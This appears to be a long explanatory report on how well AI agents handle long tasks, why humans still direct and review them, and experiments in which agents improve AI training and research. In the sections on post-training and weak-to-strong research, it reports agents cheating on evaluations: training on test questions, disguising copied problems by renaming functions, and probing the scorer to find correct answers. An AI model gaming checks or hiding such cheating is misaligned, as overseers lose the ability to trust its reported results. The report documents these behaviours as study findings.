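Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is 0.8.

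The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the results might follow a simpler rule, like that of radioactive decay. The hazard, or risk of failing in the next moment of the task, would stay constant however far the agent had got. The chance of success would then be

p(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks. If its risk of failure per hour is constant, it would succeed on a quarter of 32-hour tasks and reach 80 percent only on tasks of about 5 hours or less. An employer might be told, accurately, that the model can do two days' work. But if a failure would be serious enough to require 99 percent reliability, the employer could leave it unsupervised only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

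METR's published 80 percent horizons are even shorter than this rule predicts. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a constant hazard would give it an 80 percent horizon of about 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* by the LessWrong user tdo (2025). In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. A constant hazard would predict an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes. These models fail on short tasks more often than their performance on long ones would suggest.

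Gus Hamilton, who reanalysed METR's data, offers an explanation in which the hazard falls as the task goes on. An agent might misunderstand the task at the beginning, for example, but become less likely to fail once it has found a workable approach. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, a standard way to describe risks that change over time:

p(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

The scale λ depends on the model's overall ability. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls. Hamilton estimated κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. GPT-5's two horizons correspond to a κ of about 0.67, and those of Opus 4.6 to one between 0.4 and 0.5. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. The difference is considerable for a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours:

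| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Falling hazard (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Longest task with 80% success | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 16% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 3% |

A falling hazard makes a model more likely to succeed on very long projects but less reliable on short ones. Hamilton saw no sign that κ improves with model size, but warned against reading too much into these uncertain estimates.

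Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern even if the hazard never fell. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if each run were a coin toss, a model would succeed in all six on only about 2 percent of tasks. So part of the apparent fall in the hazard probably comes from mixing tasks a model can do with tasks it can't. Short tasks it can't do lower its success rate at short lengths, and long tasks it can do raise the rate at long lengths.

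Whether a model fails at random or always fails the same tasks matters when deciding what to delegate, because trying again only helps with random failures. A model with a modest average score could still be very useful to someone who knew in advance which tasks it would get right, but without that knowledge, someone has to check every result.

### How precise are the latest horizons?

METR's tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the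 exact number literally, partly because METR often had to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to the collection. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks extend the top of the scale so that it can measure better models, but testing them on people is expensive.

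The rate of progress is more certain than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how long people need. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Newsroom America reports that METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling about every four months in recent years. Ord cautions that if the cost of running agents has grown faster than their horizons, part of this progress comes from spending more on compute.

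Equal steps on METR's scale are also not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small change in ability can also greatly change an 80 percent horizon in this range, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes.

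The gap between these horizons and everyday work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates METR's trend to an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares each company's estimate with the horizon for its own models instead of the best available model.

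Neither set of ratios measures an error in METR's results, because METR did not measure the horizons that Naam extrapolates. Naam converted them from scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Critics have questioned whether that index is suitable and whether some of the companies' tasks were possible. But the direction of the gap is probably right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports, according to Newsroom America, that the company's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

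### The budget at which people become cheaper

A time horizon does not fully specify how much an agent may spend, and more money buys more attempts and experiments. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that does specify spending, called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, counting labour, use of the model and experiments. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

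METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. Two prolific contributors suggested in interviews that each further 1 percent reduction takes around 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $2,500.

The agents started from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. METR spent more than $10,000 on its runs, then timed the agents' final programs again and found no real gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. Training times vary by chance, and these agents had kept their luckiest results. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, and that the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of effort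 into the contest.

METR explains this pattern by comparing research to picking apples. Agents can reach only some of the apples, perhaps more cheaply than people can, and once those are gone, further spending achieves little. A second agent of the same kind would search the same branches. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the better models' changes were usable, but described most of them as parameter adjustments. If the comparison holds more generally, a benchmark with a small budget tests agents under the conditions in which they compare best with people.

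The result depends on an uncertain estimate of what human work costs. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. A better set-up would have saved money, but METR doubts it would have produced a much larger speed-up. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on this contest. Such training could have made the agents look better than they would on a fresh problem. The experiment did not test newer models, such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, or people working with agents, which is the most common arrangement in practice.

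### When tests understate ability

Some tests make models look worse than they are. A model with a poor scaffold or too little time may fail a task it could otherwise complete, and a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three leading models in four set-ups, using 180 transcripts. Telling the models to help the user check the answer raised one model's score to the top of the scale but made no measurable difference to another's. If the first model had been tested in only one set-up, its score would have depended heavily on which instructions the testers chose.

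METR's method may also overstate people's performance, because it calculates the length of most tasks from successful human attempts and ignores the failed ones. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that Claude Opus 4.5's success rate no longer falls more steeply than theirs. If a model's success rate falls more slowly than people's, there is no task length beyond which people keep an advantage. However, METR's testers are new to each project, and the comparison could be different for employees who know the project well.

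A more general objection is that the gap may only be a delay. If the 80 percent horizon follows the same path as the 50 percent horizon, then after a few more doublings, models will be fairly dependable at tasks they now complete half the time. With a doubling time of four months, GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was about 10 months behind its 50 percent horizon, and Opus 4.6's was 14 or 15 months behind, so on these figures the delay is getting longer. But the Opus 4.6 estimate is doubtful. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* notes that some METR staff suspect noise has inflated the 50 percent horizons of recent models.

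The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence that models are catching up, since that benchmark deliberately leaves out the instructions. Models have also improved at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR considered their work "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Naam's figures are evidence against models catching up, because OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. But those figures cover only four months at one company, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain hard to establish for work that can't be checked automatically.

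## What do human managers still supply, and why has it not been handed over?

People who direct AI agents choose the problem, explain what the agent can't find out for itself, divide up the work, point out where it went wrong, and finally check whatever a program can't. Good managers do the same for human staff. Each of these jobs has proved harder to hand over than writing the code or the report.

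### What people do when they direct agents

The most detailed account comes from software development. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, because confidentiality agreements made people elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers did not watch anyone work, and agents have improved a lot since then, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of supervision exist than of how much of each a current agent needs.

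These developers already knew what they wanted to build. Senior people usually decide that, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates with the company's own staff. A new engineer might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic, Claude can now take on the network problem, where people supply the goal but not the method. It is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

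Human managers also supply context that nobody has written down. Experienced programmers think about security, speed and ease of maintenance without being told to, while the agents in the interviews often needed explicit instructions. One developer gave the example of a program for a journey with a break at one stop. The agent would write code for exactly that journey instead of making the length of the break adjustable. Many projects have a file of standing instructions for the agent, and one developer called this file the most important asset he maintained. But developers often couldn't tell in advance how much they had to explain, or when explaining would take more effort than doing the work themselves.

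Developers also divided the work. Some drafted a plan with the agent, split it into small pieces they could test separately, and wrote the few most important lines themselves. One learned to do this after leaving an agent alone on a large project. The agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere, so the parts no longer fitted together. Because the pieces were small, developers rarely watched an agent while it worked.

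Feedback was less effective with agents than it would be with a colleague. One developer found that correcting an agent that had gone off course seldom helped, so they would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

How carefully developers checked an agent's work depended on who would rely on it. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on his knowledge of how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. In between, Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts: assuming the agent had followed its plan, taking passed tests as proof of correct code, skimming, and trusting the agent in areas the developer didn't know. The second shortcut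 can be risky. In METR's study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but models with similar training may make the same mistake.

### How good is Claude's judgement?

Anthropic has published two measurements of how much of this direction Claude still needs. The first covers its staff's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, sorted by difficulty. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One such session began after a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging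 setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

A session counted as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Another Claude model judged this, and it could easily miss an error that appeared only later. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge, for example, was far too lenient with newer models. Engineers also choose which problems to give Claude, and their choices may have changed over the six months. The rise from 26 to 76 percent is probably too large for these effects to explain, but it is a rise in Claude's ability to solve problems that an engineer had already chosen.

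The second measurement is closer to research judgement. Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating something, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked out a moment in each when the researcher took a detour that held up the work. It showed various Claude models only the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

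Anthropic picked all 129 of these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Suppose a model were exactly as good as the researchers, and both sides' ideas varied in quality by luck. If the test included only moments when the researcher's idea was in the worse half of their usual range, the model would win 75 percent of the time. So Claude's score of 64 percent on researchers' bad moments does not show that its judgement is better than theirs, or even as good.

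In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time, so the judge evidently did not favour Claude's ideas regardless of quality. If the two sets are typical of weak and strong moments, and a session contained only those two kinds, more than two thirds of the moments would have to be weak for Claude to have the better idea more often than the researcher.

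The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence because Anthropic gave the models the same kind of test. It suggests that Claude is becoming more useful as a second opinion. A researcher who let Claude make every decision would avoid some detours but lose many good moves, and nobody can tell the weak moments from the strong ones until the session is over.

### When delegation saves time

Whether it makes sense to delegate depends on how long checking takes as well as on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a task takes a person H hours, an agent gets it right with probability p, and reviewing the agent's work takes R hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, then

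expected human time = R + (1 − p) × H

For an 8-hour task with a 70 percent success rate and one hour of review, the expected human time is 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4 hours, which saves 4.6 hours. The saving disappears when the review time R equals p × H, the success rate times the task length, which is 5.6 hours here. The table gives the expected human time for the same task with other success rates and review times.

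| Success rate | 1 hour of review | 3 hours of review | 5.6 hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 hours | 7.0 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 70% | 3.4 hours | 5.4 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 3.8 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 99% | 1.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.7 hours |

When review is slow, a better model doesn't help much. In the last column, even a model that never failed would need 5.6 hours of a person's time if someone reviewed everything it did.

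Mollick does a similar calculation in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*. For a seven-hour task from GDPval, with a 72 percent chance that GPT-5.2 does at least as well as an expert and an hour of review, he estimates a saving of three hours. The formula gives about four hours, but it leaves out the time needed to write the instructions. It also assumes that people start again after a failed draft, when they can often repair it, so in that respect it is too pessimistic.

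*GDPval* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also estimates how much time experts save if they review each AI draft and do the task themselves when the draft isn't good enough. Lijo (2026) goes through the numbers for GPT-5 in *Counting the Bandages*. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, which the model produced in about four and a half minutes. Experts preferred the model's version to a professional's 39 percent of the time. If they accept only those drafts and do the rest themselves, they work 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If they keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough, they work 1.39 times as fast, but this assumes that the model is just as likely to succeed after a failure as on its first try. Models often fail the same tasks repeatedly, so the real gain from trying again would be smaller.

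Lijo also calculates that even if every draft were perfect, experts who still reviewed each one would work at most 3.56 times as fast. That limit applies to models newer than GPT-5 too, though they do much better on GDPval. OpenAI's announcement described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure includes only the model's time.

### Errors that reviewers miss

The formula so far assumes that review catches every failure. If it catches only a share s, and each missed failure later costs C hours to put right, then

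expected human time = R + (1 − p) × s × H + (1 − p) × (1 − s) × C

If the reviewer of the same 8-hour task catches only 80 percent of failures, the first two terms fall from 3.4 hours with a perfect reviewer to 2.92, because nobody redoes the failures the reviewer misses. Careless reviewing therefore looks like higher productivity on a timesheet. But 6 percent of the tasks now contain an error that somebody will discover later. If each of these errors adds 40 hours, the true total is 5.3 hours. If each adds more than about 85 hours, the person would have saved time by working alone, assuming their own work had no errors.

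Lijo calculates this break-even point for an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks, so the AI was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

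In Lijo's model of how long a person should check an AI's draft, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. If the AI errs in 20 percent of drafts, the person should check each one for about 16 minutes; if it errs in 2 percent, about four. In both cases checking stops when the remaining risk is 0.85 percent, so the better AI makes the work faster but just as many errors get through. Quality improves only when the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85 percent, and at that point checking is no longer worth the time.

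It is hard to know when a model has reached that point. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, a company would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors. A company that produces thousands of similar reports could do this, but a manager with a dozen different projects could not. The checks might also have to be repeated for a new version of the model. This partly explains why people keep supervising models that seldom seem to fail.

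Another model could do the checking instead. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts and could look up each one. When 30 percent of the briefs contained an error and Lijo gave Sonnet that rate, it let no errors through. When he gave it a false rate of 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5 percent of the briefs. Telling it to treat claims about the drafts' reliability as unverified didn't help. Sonnet checked well when it looked up the right figure, but how much it looked up depended on the error rate a person had given it. The experiment tested only one model, with the costs of checking and of errors written into its instructions.

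Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. It found in retrospect that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed these bugs, so Claude's review is a useful addition to theirs, but it would still have missed the other two thirds. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

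### Four explanations

The cost of checking doesn't explain everything, since people also choose the problems and supply the context. There are four common explanations for why they still have to, and each leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Models don't learn on the job | An agent's hundredth task for a company goes no better than its first, unless somebody writes down the lessons |
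| People and scaffolds manage models badly | The same model does much better and needs less direction with a better scaffold |
| Organisations adapt slowly | Individuals and new firms delegate far more than established firms with the same models |
| Someone must answer for the result | People check important work even when the model is reliable, and relax when nobody depends on it |

### Learning on the job

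A new employee may need as much explanation as an agent in the first week, but much less after a year. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so whatever an agent learns about a company has to fit into the text it is working with or into notes it rereads next time. The developer whose agent forgot its own technical decisions ran into this limit, and the files of standing instructions are a way around it. Another developer noticed that agents became less reliable after 30 minutes or an hour, when they had accumulated too much text.

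Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, regards this as a fundamental defect. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that an agent's picture of the world will always need updating because the world is so much more complex than the agent. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a network learned earlier. Sutton, who has a company to promote, considers it "totally curable". Google Research's *The sleep framework* also presents a method for helping language models retain new knowledge. Until agents that learn continuously do ordinary jobs, it's hard to judge how much management they would save.

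Missing experience can't be the whole explanation, because agents still fail many of the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which give them everything they need. Having the right information available isn't enough either. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart even when working from Epoch's own examples. Learning on the job would help most with unwritten context and feedback, because corrections would then last beyond a single session.

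### Mismanaged geniuses

In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) think existing models are already good enough for the next leap in capability, but that people use them poorly. Most scaffolds divide up work in ways that a human engineer devised for one kind of problem. A model might do better if it decided how to split a task into parts, each similar to something it saw in training, and then gave those parts to other copies of itself. They hypothesize that teaching models to do this would be much cheaper than making them larger.

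Their preferred scaffold is the recursive language model, which writes code to break up its input and call further models on the pieces. In one test, a small model had to find eight items hidden in about a million tokens, or word fragments. It solved almost none of the problems at first, but solved all of them after training on an easier version with one item in 32,000 tokens. It had learned a way of dividing the work that carried over to inputs 30 times longer.

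Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, tried the scaffold on 500 problems made up of many connected steps. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent alone and 50.6 percent with the scaffold. Although its overall score improved, rising from 37 to 93 percent on chess problems, it fell from 26 to 6 percent in mathematics. Zhang read the failed attempts and found that the model often tried brute force until it ran out of time and seldom checked its helpers' answers. He asked Claude Code to study the attempts overnight and write some tips. With these, GPT-5.2 reached 65.6 percent without retraining.

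This is good evidence that management matters, and it also shows a model doing some of the managing. But Claude wrote the tips after studying attempts at the same set of problems, so they might help less with a new kind of problem. A person had also noticed that something was wrong and decided it was worth fixing.

Independent tests of scaffolds give mixed results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points with runs spoiled by a software fault excluded, or by 14 points with those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 4 to 6 points. Some of these differences may be due to tools, since one scaffold had a different set. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning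 to save money.

Scaffolds seem to affect success less in programming. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding agents with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, which METR had not tuned to either model. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7 percent of statistical resamples of the results, and Codex with GPT-5 beat its METR counterpart in 14.5 percent. Companies had put a great deal of work into both products, though mainly for use with a person present. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. A poor scaffold may therefore increase expense and waiting time more than it increases failures.

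The hypothesis is most convincing for division of work, which is what the experiments tested. In all of them, the problem and the standard for a right answer came from somewhere else. A better scaffold could help a model carry out a manager's vague request, but it couldn't supply what the manager had left out.

### Slow organisations

Another possibility is that models could already do much more if companies let them. In an interview published by the software vendor Valence, Mollick describes employees who hide their use of AI because company policies from 2023 are unclear and they fear punishment, or because they worry they might lose their jobs if they show how much time they save. Someone with a proposal may wait five to seven months for the company's AI council to hear it. These are one observer's impressions, but a better model would not remove the obstacles he describes.

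Mollick's teaching shows what people can do without such obstacles. He asked executive MBA students, few of whom had ever written code, to create a startup in four days. He estimates that they got about ten times as far as earlier students had in a semester. There was no comparison group, and a prototype with no customers is an easy test. He attributes their success to management experience, since they knew how to define a task and could recognise a faulty financial model. The result therefore supports better management as much as fewer rules.

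Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) reports that many organisations struggle to get any benefit from adding agents to their teams. Some of the complaints are about the agents themselves, which ignore instructions or waste time on tasks that older software could do just as well. It can be hard to tell from outside whether the problem is slow adoption or weak models.

Old habits may explain why an insurance company delegates less to AI than Anthropic does, but they don't explain why Anthropic still needs managers. AI developers know the models well, can build whatever scaffold they like and have strong reasons to delegate. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's main codebase, yet people there still set the direction of research and reviewed the results.

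### Answering for the result

An employer can hand a task to an agent but still has to answer for the outcome, often to a customer or a court. The interviews with developers fit this explanation. The developer who read every line had colleagues relying on that knowledge of the code, while the one who let agents work unchecked was building demonstrations whose design didn't matter. But demonstrations are also easier for agents, because they don't have to fit into a large body of existing code, so the difference may partly reflect what the agents were able to do. The law also requires supervision in some fields. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, however capable the model is.

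But being responsible for a result doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a rational employee can check too little. The employee bears the whole effort of checking but only part of the damage from an error. In the paper's worked example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the institution, and the employee's effort counts only 30 percent as much to the institution as to the employee. The institution therefore wants more checking than the employee will choose to do. In the model, employees gain most by delegating either everything or nothing, so a slight improvement in the AI can move someone from doing all the work to delegating all of it. The model also predicts that people who are good at finding errors become more valuable to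 the institution, while others may become less valuable than they were without AI.

Employers face a similar temptation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation gets cheaper as computing power grows, while checking gets more expensive because experts are scarce and mistakes take time to show up. Companies may then use unchecked work instead of slowing down. If so, a person will still be named as responsible for the work after they have stopped paying attention to it, because someone has to answer for the result.

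Attention may also decline with practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on automation since the 1980s and argue that people who supervise machines gradually lose the skills they need to do so. They do the work less often, approve requests out of habit, and are least prepared when something goes wrong. Evidence on AI agents is still early, and the paper argues for a position. But if the effect is real, managers would have trouble noticing it. Suppose the reviewer of the 8-hour task goes from catching 80 percent of failures to catching half. The time on the timesheet falls from 2.9 hours to 2.2, which looks like progress, but the share of finished tasks with an undiscovered error rises from 6 to 15 percent. Delegation then saves time only if a missed error takes less than about 39 hours to fix, down from 85.

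## What happens when AI agents are left to improve AI on their own?

A computer can score every attempt at some AI research problems, so researchers have let agents work on them for hours or days at a time. In all these experiments, people chose the goal and the scoring method, but they left the agents increasingly free to decide how to reach the goal.

### Making training faster

Anthropic runs the same test whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring method, and Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. Anthropic reports that by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four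 to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Claude has clearly become much better at this task, but Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic also doesn't estimate what a person could achieve in a week, so the comparison covers only a person's first few hours of work.

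In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, an AI agent tried to improve training code that was already well optimised. The agent follows a procedure that Karpathy wrote (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, *autoresearch*, 2026). It may edit only one file. After each change, it trains a small language model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text. It keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried roughly 700 changes in about two days and kept about 20. Together, these made training to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, about 11 percent faster.

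Only about 3 percent of the changes were worth keeping. That is acceptable when a trial takes five minutes, because 700 trials take about 58 hours. If each trial took a day, the same search would last almost two years, and it would matter much more which changes the agent tried first. Most of the successful changes adjusted existing settings. Some only changed the random seed, which determines the random choices made in a training run. Karpathy said the adjustments were real and he had not found them himself, but he called the agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

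Google has used a similar search on its own systems. Cunningham and Shetty cite the company's report that its coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power. Google could measure both results directly, as Karpathy could with his five-minute trials.

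### Choosing how to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the method to the agent. It concerns post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The researchers gave each agent a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one powerful chip. They chose the benchmark, and therefore how the model would be scored. The agent found its own training data, chose a training method and wrote all the code.

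The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. The base models scored 18.1 percent without further training when their instructions included a few worked examples, so much of the improvement may have come from teaching them to answer in the right format. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1 percent.

Agents sometimes beat a model's own developers on a single skill. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a test of calling software tools correctly, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. Google had to make its version good at many things, whereas the agent only had to improve its score on this test. The result is useful for a developer who needs a specialised model, but it doesn't show that an agent could produce a general assistant.

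Some agents also broke the rule against training on the test questions. An AI judge flagged Opus 4.6 for this in 12 of 84 runs, more than any other agent. In one case, it had copied test problems and renamed their functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, so detected cheating earned no credit.

Scores have risen quickly since. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper about a new post-training system, lists 19.0 percent for GPT-5.4, 27.2 for GPT-5.5 and 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new system reached 39.0 percent, still 12 points below the official versions.

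### Working on an open research question

Anthropic gave agents a research problem in an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method recovers:

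gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is its score after training with the weak model's help. If W is 60, C is 80 and S is 70, the method has recovered half the gap between W and C.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. A team of nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers had chosen the problem, the models, the data and how to score the results. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum.

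The agents had some advantages in this comparison. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents also started with the researchers' code and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. But the agents' time cost $22 an hour, so a laboratory could easily afford the extra hours.

People also guided the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague place to start, such as reweighting the training data. Without these different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. More detailed guidance was harmful because when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, the agents could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

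The agents raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new data.

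Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes tests of whether methods that agents developed on chat data also worked elsewhere. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, while the second-best recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the model's preferences too crudely, and a single attempt with one idea is weak evidence either way. Anthropic acknowledges that the problem it picked was unusually well suited to automation, since most questions in alignment research have no single objective score.

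### Improving the research agent itself

Weco, a company that builds research agents, uses one agent to improve another. Its agent AIDE writes machine-learning programs, tests them and refines the promising ones. In AIDE², a second agent rewrites parts of AIDE's code, such as its prompts and search strategy, then tries the new version on a varied set of tasks and keeps it only if it beats the previous best. According to Noqta, AIDE² found seven successive improvements in 100 steps over eight days. The process still depends on a score and, as AI Engineer notes, on fixed budgets for evaluating each version.

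AIDE² is closer to recursive self-improvement than the other experiments because it produces a better research agent. But it improves only the scaffold. The outer agent runs on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agent on Gemini 3 Flash, and neither model changes.

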